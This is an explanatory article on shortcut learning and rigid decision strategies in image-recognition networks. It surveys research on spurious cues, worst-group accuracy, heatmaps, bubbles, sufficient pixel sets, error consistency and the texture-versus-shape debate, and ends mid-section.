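# Shortcut learning and rigid decision strategies in image-recognition models

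## What is a shortcut in image recognition?

An image-recognition model is a computer program that predicts what a picture shows from its pixels. The most common kind, an image classifier, picks one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Nearly all image-recognition models today are deep neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on examples. Many of these networks score as well as people on standard tests, but some do so in a way nobody intended. For example, a network can label thousands of cow photographs correctly because they show grass, then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

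A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. This definition, now the usual one, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A decision rule, or strategy, is the way a model or a person turns the cues in an image into an answer. A cue is any property of the image that can help with the answer, such as an outline, a surface texture, a colour or a background.

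### How training leaves the rule open

To train a classifier, developers collect images x₁ … xₙ and attach the correct label y to each. The network f, with parameters θ, produces a guess for every image. A loss function ℓ turns each guess into a penalty, which is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training procedure then adjusts θ in many small steps to lower the average penalty:

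L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula contains images, labels and guesses, but no term for which properties of a cow should matter. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and developers have limited control over which one the procedure finds.

Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the collected images that they kept out of training. This is called an in-distribution test because the test images, though new to the model, come from the same source as the training images. It detects when a model has merely memorised its training images, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on images from that source, even with more test images.

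Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing, so it had been using location. The shortcuts available to a network depend partly on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have taken this one.

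Random splitting also removes evidence that a correlation is unstable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of cow photographs from two countries, where green pasture is behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in the other. This difference is a sign that the link between cows and green is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs hides the difference, because the training and test images then have the same mix of the two countries.

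### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four sets, each inside the one before. For each set, the star and moon task provides an example of a rule that belongs to that set but to none of the smaller ones.

| Set | What a rule must do to belong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel |
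| Training solutions | Label the training images correctly | Memorise every training image |
| In-distribution solutions | Also label new images from the same source correctly | Answer by location |
| Intended solutions | Also work on images from a changed source | Answer by shape |

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but does not carry over reliably to images from other sources. It differs from overfitting, the older and more familiar failure, in which a model gets its training images right but new images from the same source wrong. An in-distribution test, which uses new images from the same source, therefore exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, and a model that relies on a shortcut often scores very well on it.

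A network that relies on a shortcut can still generalise to new images, but in a way its developers did not want. A network that has learned to associate sheep with green hills will apply that link quite widely. Geirhos and colleagues mention a lush hillside with no animals that a network might caption as a herd of grazing sheep.

A shortcut is a rule that can fail on ordinary, unaltered photographs, whereas an adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to see, to make a model answer wrongly. The two are related because the alterations change patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label well in the training data. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

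A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use, can reveal a shortcut. Researchers call images from the changed source out-of-distribution. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a classifier under one such shift, using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal images from locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations in the same region. The background may explain part of this increase, but it cannot explain all of it, because new locations still more than doubled the error rate, from 8% to 20%, when the researchers cropped each picture to the animal. A drop in accuracy under a shift is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but to establish one, an experimenter has to vary the suspected cue while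 keeping the rest of the image the same.

### Cows, camels and worst-group accuracy

The most popular example of a shortcut began with a figure in the same camera-trap paper. A commercial labelling service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment about a network trained to tell cows from camels using images of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. Later writers sometimes wrongly credit Beery and colleagues with training such a classifier.

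Suppose the training set has 1,000 images of cows and 1,000 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), which presents a set of synthetic test problems, uses rates from 95% to 99% in its cow and camel version. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in this dataset but isn't part of what "cow" means. This correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its answers on it, here through the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel".

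That rule is right exactly when an animal stands on its usual background, so its accuracy equals q, the share of test images with the usual background. The same rule scores 95% on a test that matches the training data (q = 0.95), 50% where backgrounds are random, and 5% where they are reversed. A second rule that uses the animal itself, and is right 90% of the time whatever the background, scores 90% on all three tests. It therefore scores lower than the shortcut on the test that matches the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes the same point about training, describing background colour as an easy signal whose use "barely hurts the loss".

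Because the match between background and animal is imperfect, the evidence against the shortcut is already in the data. An average hides it. Splitting the images by label and background brings it out:

| Group | Images | Share of all images | Accuracy of "grass means cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 47.5% | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 47.5% | 100% |
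| Camel on grass | 50 | 2.5% | 0% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its share, which gives 0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% + 0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% = 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 0%. For the rule based on the animal, both accuracies are 90%.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four figures, is the lowest accuracy the model can have on any new test made up of these same four groups, whatever their proportions. This is because accuracy on such a test is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. The limit does not apply to a cow in snow, which belongs to none of the groups. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to have guessed that background was the cue worth splitting by.

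Real networks rely on shortcuts to varying degrees, seldom as completely as the network in the example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, so that most birds matched their surroundings. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network labelled every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on the in-distribution test, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. A rule based on background alone would have scored zero on that combination, so the network must have used the bird as well.

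### Rigid strategies

The term "shortcut" describes where a rule fails, not how the rule weights a cue as circumstances change. A rigid strategy keeps giving a cue the same weight even when the cue becomes absent, useless or misleading, while a flexible one shifts that weight to the remaining evidence.

The simplest rigid rule is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, contrast it with neural networks, in which the important features can differ from one picture to the next. A network may recognize one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails. Networks can therefore vary the weight they give each feature, but only experiments can show whether they do so in the right way when a cue stops working.

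A model can rely rigidly on a sound cue. For example, a classifier might identify animals only by their outline, which is a good guide to whether an animal is a cow and doesn't depend on the background. In a close-up of a cow's flank, though, the outline is missing, so the classifier can only guess, while a farmer would go by the hide. Background can also be used flexibly. A birdwatcher who sees a distant brown blur on a lake may reasonably take the lake as evidence for a duck, then disregard that evidence once the bird comes near. The rule "grass means cow" is both a shortcut and rigid, since it gives grass full weight even when a camel is clearly visible standing on it.

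Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the developers wanted. The classifier in the example does what they asked if they wanted it to go by outline. But if they wanted it to use any evidence available, its rule is also a shortcut, because it fails on close-ups.

A model's flexibility can be judged by comparing it with people. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people recognised actions from the body, the background or both. They still performed well when either source was missing. Standard networks trained on whole frames showed a very different pattern of results. Background does influence people, who respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, but Geirhos and colleagues note that people's answers suffer much less when the context is missing.

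### Clever Hans

Shortcut learning is often called the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that the horse understood them. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with number cards and reported in *Clever Hans* that 98% of the answers were right when the questioner knew the number on the card, and 8% when nobody present knew it. In another series, with large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he certainly could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the tapping reached the correct number.

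The public demonstrations had the same weakness as an in-distribution test. Because the questioner knew the answer, the horse would tap the same number of times whether he counted or watched the questioner's head. His strategy was also rigid. Without the cue he did not switch to counting; he tapped 14 times when shown an 8 and 17 times when shown a 10. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the name Clever Hans to image classifiers after finding one that recognised horses largely by a source tag printed in the corner of the photographs.

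### Definitions still differ

Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails under a distribution shift. The second includes any feature whose link to the label is not causal, and the third includes any feature that small adversarial changes can disrupt. These definitions do not always cover the same cases. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon drives both tides and moonlight, so the tidal range predicts how bright the night will be without causing it. This correlation is spurious under a causal definition, but a model that used it would keep working.

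The surveys also disagree about what makes a cue spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a spurious correlation can be perfect within a dataset, so the task should decide, not the strength of the correlation. If the task is to sort birds by habitat, the water behind a duck is a relevant cue and the shape of its bill is a spurious one. This view seems sounder, since the star and moon network failed by relying on a cue that always matched the label in training.

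Few papers use a formal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and recorded why each called a correlation spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper. The most common reason was failure to generalise (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), potential for harm (28%) and difference from human judgement (18%). Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality, the standard test in statistics. Failure to generalise is an incomplete criterion as papers usually state it, because no rule works on every conceivable set of images and authors rarely specify which sets theirs should handle.

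## How do researchers find out what a model relies on?

Researchers cannot tell which cue led to an answer by reading a neural network's millions of parameters, so they study how the network behaves. Some change the image and see whether the answer changes, some trace an answer back to the pixels that led to it, and others compare the mistakes of two models image by image. Each method measures something slightly different, so two methods can give different results for the same model without either being wrong.

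### Putting cues in conflict

An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so the answer "cat" does not show which of them the model used. To separate the two, researchers make cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They use neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. A model that answers "cat" is following shape, and one that answers "elephant" is following texture. The standard test set contains 1,200 cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*).

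The usual summary of the results is shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a model's answer matches the shape on 270 of the 1,200 images, the texture on 30, and neither on the other 900. Its shape bias is 270/300, or 90%, although it recognised the shape in fewer than a quarter of the images. Wolff and colleagues point out this weakness. A shape bias therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of discarded answers.

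A cue-conflict test measures which of two disagreeing cues a model follows, but not how well the model could use the other cue alone. A model that follows texture in most conflicts may still recognise outlines well when there is no texture.

### Removing or weakening a cue

To find out how well a model performs without a cue, researchers remove the cue and measure the change in accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used two kinds of images without surface texture. One kind, made with an edge detector, resembles a line drawing of an object, and the other is a solid black silhouette. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. The networks had been trained to choose among 1,000 finer classes, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the classes within each category, such as all the dog breeds for "dog".

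Few image alterations remove only one cue. A silhouette lacks texture, but it also lacks colour and all the lines inside the outline, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing any of these. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the coarse layout. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test images raised a model's shape bias without retraining it, so differences in image preparation can look like differences in strategy. They attribute most of the very high shape bias reported for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, to a step that shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels. Earlier researchers had suggested that its generative training was the cause.

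Accuracy without a cue also doesn't show how much a model relied on the cue when it was present. If accuracy barely falls, the model may never have used the cue, or it may have been flexible enough to switch to another when the first was removed.

### Swapping the background

Researchers can isolate the effect of a background more easily than that of a texture, because they can change the background without altering the object. They cut the object out and paste it into a new scene. If the model's answer changes while the object's pixels stay the same, the new scene caused the change.

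The waterbird images of Sagawa and colleagues, described in the previous section, work this way. Every image is a composite, so a waterbird on water has the same cut edges and mismatched lighting as a waterbird on land. Comparing pasted pictures with untouched photographs instead would mix the effect of the new background with the effect of pasting.

Researchers can also blank out the background. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, showed people such pictures for a tenth of a second and asked which of two objects each had contained. People were right 93% of the time, but the pictures they found hard were often not the ones that other viewers found hard with the background in place. The consistency between the two patterns of difficulty was only 0.38, compared with 0.56 for pictures that kept the regions people had found most useful in a separate experiment. The object was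 usually enough for a correct answer, but this doesn't mean that people ignore the background when it is present. Likewise, a network that scores well on cut-out objects may still rely on the background in whole pictures.

### Heatmaps

All the methods so far require someone to suspect a particular cue. A heatmap can suggest one by colouring each pixel of an image according to its influence on the model's answer. There are many ways to calculate that influence. Gradient methods calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the answer. Occlusion methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the model's confidence falls.

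Lapuschkin and colleagues used a third approach, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score for an answer, f(x), among the pixels so that the shares R_p add up to the whole:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

The calculation starts at the output and moves back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j hands its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions z:

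R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

For example, if a unit has a share of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units in the previous layer, those units get shares of 4 and 2.

The researchers applied the method to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on horses. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the source tag, a small line of text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

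Two experiments confirmed what the heatmap had suggested. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Studying thousands of heatmaps by eye is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. For the older classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

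The same analysis found that the deep network, which had looked sound on horses, was using border padding as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps centred on this padding, and changing how the padding was made strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, which is good evidence that clustering can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected, at least when the cue tends to appear in the same part of the picture.

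Heatmaps are less objective than they look because they depend heavily on the researcher's choice of method. Muzellec and colleagues computed heatmaps for 11 network designs with 12 methods. Maps of the same network made with two different methods differed much more than maps of separately trained copies of a network made with the same method. A single heatmap therefore needs the kind of follow-up that Lapuschkin and colleagues carried out with the tag.

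### Bubbles

Heatmap methods based on gradients or relevance need access to the inside of the model, which rules out people and animals. The bubbles method needs only their answers. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced it in *Bubbles*, for research on human vision. The experimenter covers an image with a mask that has a few small, soft-edged openings at random positions, asks what the image shows, and repeats this with many different masks. For each location, the result is

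(total visibility on correct trials) / (total visibility on all trials)

If people are right more often when the eyes of a face are visible than when the chin is, the eyes get the higher value.

Random masks can be used in the same way with every observer, which allows direct comparisons. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) used them to compare rats with a standard convolutional network in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*. When objects changed in size, position or angle, the rats relied on the same features more consistently than the network did. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* reports that the useful features mostly varied from person to person, so averages over observers can mislead.

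Bubbles experiments are also expensive. Muzellec and colleagues made 50 masks for each of 40 pictures and needed about 36,000 human trials.

*Troubles with bubbles* (Murray and Gold, 2004) raises the more serious objection that the masks can change the strategy they are meant to measure. Suppose a face has five features that would each identify it, and an observer normally looks at one. With most of the face hidden, the observer has to use whichever feature is visible, and after enough trials all five appear on the map. Gosselin and Schyns had run a control experiment in which people identified faces about as well from the marked regions alone as from whole faces. Murray and Gold reply that this result is equally likely if people normally use only some of those regions.

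Researchers also tested whether the bubbles method, which shows an image only through small openings, changes the strategy it is meant to measure. Observers judged whether an illusory square, suggested by four notched discs, was fat or thin. In earlier experiments that added visual noise to the whole figure, people used the entire vertical sides of the square, including the stretches between the discs where nothing is drawn. Small openings break up that illusion, and the observers' strategies changed drastically. A bubbles map is therefore best read as a map of what an observer can use when most of the image is hidden, which for a flexible observer may differ a good deal from what they use when everything is visible.

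### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

Another method looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the model's answer. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) define a sufficient set as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence in its answer above a chosen threshold when a neutral value replaces all the others. Their search hides one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss lowers confidence least, so the most important pixels stay until last. A faster version for large images hides many pixels at each step.

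On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, networks kept 99% confidence with less than 5% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Those pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were pieces of sky.

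People could rarely identify images from such fragments. Four participants who saw only 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole images.

Networks might classify a meaningless scatter of pixels confidently only because they are overconfident on strange input. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on nothing but the 5% subsets. One design reached 92.5% accuracy on the matching subsets of the test images, the same as when it was trained and tested on whole images. With randomly chosen pixels, it reached only 50%. The researchers conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. This is probably right, but the experiment does not fully establish it. A trained network had selected the pixels to support its own answer, even in the test images, so the choice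 of pixels could itself reveal the class.

Sufficient sets found for one model rarely work for another. One network classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Evidently, many different small patterns are enough to classify these images, and each network responds to its own selection. The search procedure can also affect which pixels are selected. Carter and colleagues found that one network's sets clustered along the bottom border only because of how the procedure broke ties between equally unimportant pixels.

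Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared sufficient sets across 15 models of five architectures, or basic designs. Their search hides large blocks of the image, keeps the combinations of visible blocks that preserve the model's answer, and divides these into ever smaller pieces. It then ranks the pixels by importance and reveals them in that order until the model gives its original answer again. The table shows results for the most accurate model of each architecture. An overlap of 0 means that two sets share no pixels, and 1 means that they are identical.

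| Model | Accuracy | Average set, share of image | Overlap with EVA Giant's sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.4% | 1 |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge | 89.4% | 6.5% | 0.29 |
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.2% | 14.4% | 0.17 |
| Inception V4 | 84.0% | 23.0% | 0.14 |

The models clearly differ in both the size and position of their sets, but it is harder to say what a small set means. Kelly and colleagues suggest that it may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that a small set requires a model to handle an image that is almost entirely blank, which is a kind of robustness. On that reading, Inception V4 has large sets because blank areas disrupt it more. The numbers alone don't show which explanation is right.

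Set size is also not a reliable warning of mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that sets were larger for wrong answers than for right ones, by an average of 2.6 percentage points of the image area, but Carter and colleagues found larger sets for right answers. The two groups used different images, networks and tests of sufficiency. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the top answer stay the same.

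Like a bubbles map, a sufficient set does not show what the model relies on when given the whole image. Several separate sets can each be enough for the same answer, so finding one does not show that the model depends on it.

### Error consistency

Two models that are each 90% accurate on the same 100 images may get the same 10 images wrong or have no errors in common. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced for comparing people with networks, measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong. Two wrong answers to the same image count as agreement even if the answers differ.

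Some agreement happens by chance, and accurate observers agree often simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

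A value of 1 means the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance.

Take two models that are each 90% accurate and agree on 90 of 100 images. They are both right on 85 images and both wrong on 5, and each makes 5 errors that the other avoids. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

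κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

By chance, they would have shared only one error instead of five. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate models as the proportion of images on which one would have to copy the other's result, answering independently on the rest, to produce the same level of agreement. Here, that proportion is 44%.

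The measure becomes hard to interpret near perfect accuracy because there are too few errors to compare. Suppose two models each misclassify one image out of 100. κ is 1 if they fail on the same image and about −0.01 if they fail on different ones. If one model is perfect, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, unless both are perfect, in which case κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

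Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. A model that is 90% accurate and one that is 60% accurate must disagree on at least 30% of the images. The agreement expected by chance is 0.58, so κ cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.29, even if the weaker model misclassifies every image that the better one does. A low κ between a strong model and a weak one may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy more than a difference in strategy.

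Klein and colleagues recommend testing each observer on at least 1,000 images, hard enough that accuracy is about 75% and never above 90%. They found that even with 400 images, the margin of uncertainty around κ can span about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap earlier work had reported between people and machines. That gap held up in their reanalysis, but many of the reported differences between individual models did not.

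A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers use different strategies, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they use the same one, because different strategies can fail on the same images when those images are blurred or wrongly labelled. No value of κ shows which cue either observer used.

### Where the methods fall short

A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a model's answer, but not which of their properties the model used. If the marked area is a cow's flank, the model could be using the texture of the hide, its colour or the curve of the belly. The source tag was easy to identify because the corner contained little else. Kelly and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two models had very similar sufficient sets for a photograph of a home theatre, but one answered "home theater" and the other "television". A heatmap also cannot pinpoint a cue spread over the whole picture,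 such as a slight colour cast.

Conflict images have the opposite weakness, because they test a named cue but show objects that do not exist. No cat has elephant skin, so neither "cat" nor "elephant" is simply correct, and a model that answers "elephant" might never make a comparable mistake on a real photograph. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann defend artificial images by pointing to neuroscience, where researchers showed animals plain bars to learn how cells in the visual system respond. This is a fair defence of using conflict images to measure how a model weighs its cues, but showing that the model relies on a shortcut also requires evidence that it fails on images where the intended rule would still work.

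When researchers mask a cue, a network's accuracy may fall because of the large black hole in the image rather than the missing cue, since a network trained on complete photographs was probably never trained on images with such holes. To check for this, researchers can hide an equally large region elsewhere in the image and compare the drops in accuracy. They can also retrain on masked images, as Carter and colleagues did, to make the holes familiar, but this produces a new network, which may have learned a different rule from the original.

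## Do models recognise objects by texture or by shape?

In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained on ImageNet relied on shape far less than people do, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret those results. For years before that, most researchers had assumed that image classifiers recognise objects by building up their shapes, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining the edges into wheels and windows, and the last layers recognising the car.

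Part of the disagreement is over what counts as shape. Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's parts and outline. Local shape is a short stretch of contour, such as the claw of a hammer or the curve of a cup handle. Texture is a surface pattern that looks much the same throughout, such as fur or brickwork. A network could ignore global shape and still make good use of local shape.

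### Silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, on pictures that people named easily. It counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the five, out of 1,000, that the network rated most probable.

| Pictures | VGG-19 correct | AlexNet correct |
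|---|---|---|
| 40 silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 by shape, 7 by texture | not tested |
| 20 glass figurines | 2 | 0 |
| 40 outline drawings | 2 | 1 |
| 40 black silhouettes | 20 | 15 |

The wrong answers were often bizarre. VGG-19's first choice was "web site" for a glass goose and "chain" for a glass fox. For 19 of the 40 outline drawings, its top five answers included "envelope", probably because a photograph of a white envelope also consists of thin dark lines on white.

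In the filled silhouettes, VGG-19 rated the shape label above the texture label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The researchers suggest that a single piece of contour can identify many tools and instruments, whereas animals differ from each other more in their proportions. This would mean that the network was using local shape.

VGG-19 correctly identified 20 of the black silhouettes, half of the set, although they differed only in their contours. When the same silhouettes were white on a black background, it identified only 7. With red silhouettes on white it identified 9, and it labelled a red cannon "fire engine". If VGG-19 had relied only on shape, changing the colours would not have changed its answers.

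These tests share a weakness, which is that a network trained on photographs may fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture, whichever cue it normally uses. When Baker and colleagues reduced the 40 silhouettes to their outlines, VGG-19 recognised only 3, although the contours had not changed. Poor results on drawings are therefore weak evidence about how a network handles photographs.

### The cue-conflict experiment

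Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, saw the same problem in their tests with silhouettes and edge drawings. To avoid it, they devised cue-conflict images, which have as much surface detail as a photograph. They made five images for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, 1,280 in all. The standard test set contains the 1,200 images that remain after removing the 80 in which shape and texture matched. They made the images only from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly when shown separately.

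Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, became the usual example of texture bias. A much deeper network and one trained on a different collection of photographs showed a similar bias.

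People found it hard to ignore shape. When the researchers told another ten people to ignore the shapes and report the textures, they still showed a substantial shape bias. In this report's terms, people were rigid on this task, at least when they had to answer within a second and a half.

In a control experiment that deserved more attention, the researchers cut textures to the outline of an object and placed them on a white background, much as Baker and colleagues had done. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. On Baker and colleagues' filled silhouettes, VGG-19 had also rated texture higher for only 23 images and shape higher for 17. The closely related VGG-16 followed texture in 83% of the style-transfer conflicts. The two groups scored answers differently, but part of this gap probably comes from how they made the images, because style transfer spreads the texture over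 the whole picture, including the background.

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks learn to rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet images, where even classifiers that only add up evidence from small patches do well. They also showed that ResNet-50's architecture allows it to rely on shape instead. Its shape bias rose to 81% after training on images repainted in the styles of random paintings.

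### Where the texture bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated whether the bias came from the networks' design or from their training. They first used images in which shape and texture conflicted, training some networks to name the shape and others the texture. One set of images showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so that the two tasks differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small ones. The design of these networks therefore did not force them towards texture.

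The researchers then looked at data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images. A standard step cuts out a random piece of an image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece of a cat photograph may show only fur, but the network is still trained to label it "cat". When the researchers used central crops instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and also rose in the three other networks they tested.

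Other changes pushed it higher. Each row of the table adds one change to all those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
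| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network's answer matched neither cue on between 38% and 44% of images throughout, so shape bias rose because shape answers replaced texture answers. Even so, the last network recognised the shape in only 38% of the images.

The move away from texture lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture helps on an in-distribution test. On hand-drawn sketches of the same 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

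Other aspects of training and design mattered less. A ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels, by a method called SimCLR, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with labels in the ordinary way. But SimCLR uses heavy augmentation, and ordinary training with the same augmentation gave 40.4%. Replacing the network's convolutions with attention, which weighs image regions by their content, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

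Hermann and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or the texture of conflict images from the activity of a late layer in each trained network. From AlexNet, it recovered the shape of 77.9% of the images and the texture of 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Guessing would give about 6%. Both networks usually answered by texture, but their late layers still carried a good deal of information about shape. The experiment doesn't show whether that information described whole outlines or only pieces of them.

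### Removing one cue at a time

The most direct challenge to the texture account came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They raise three objections to the cue-conflict images:

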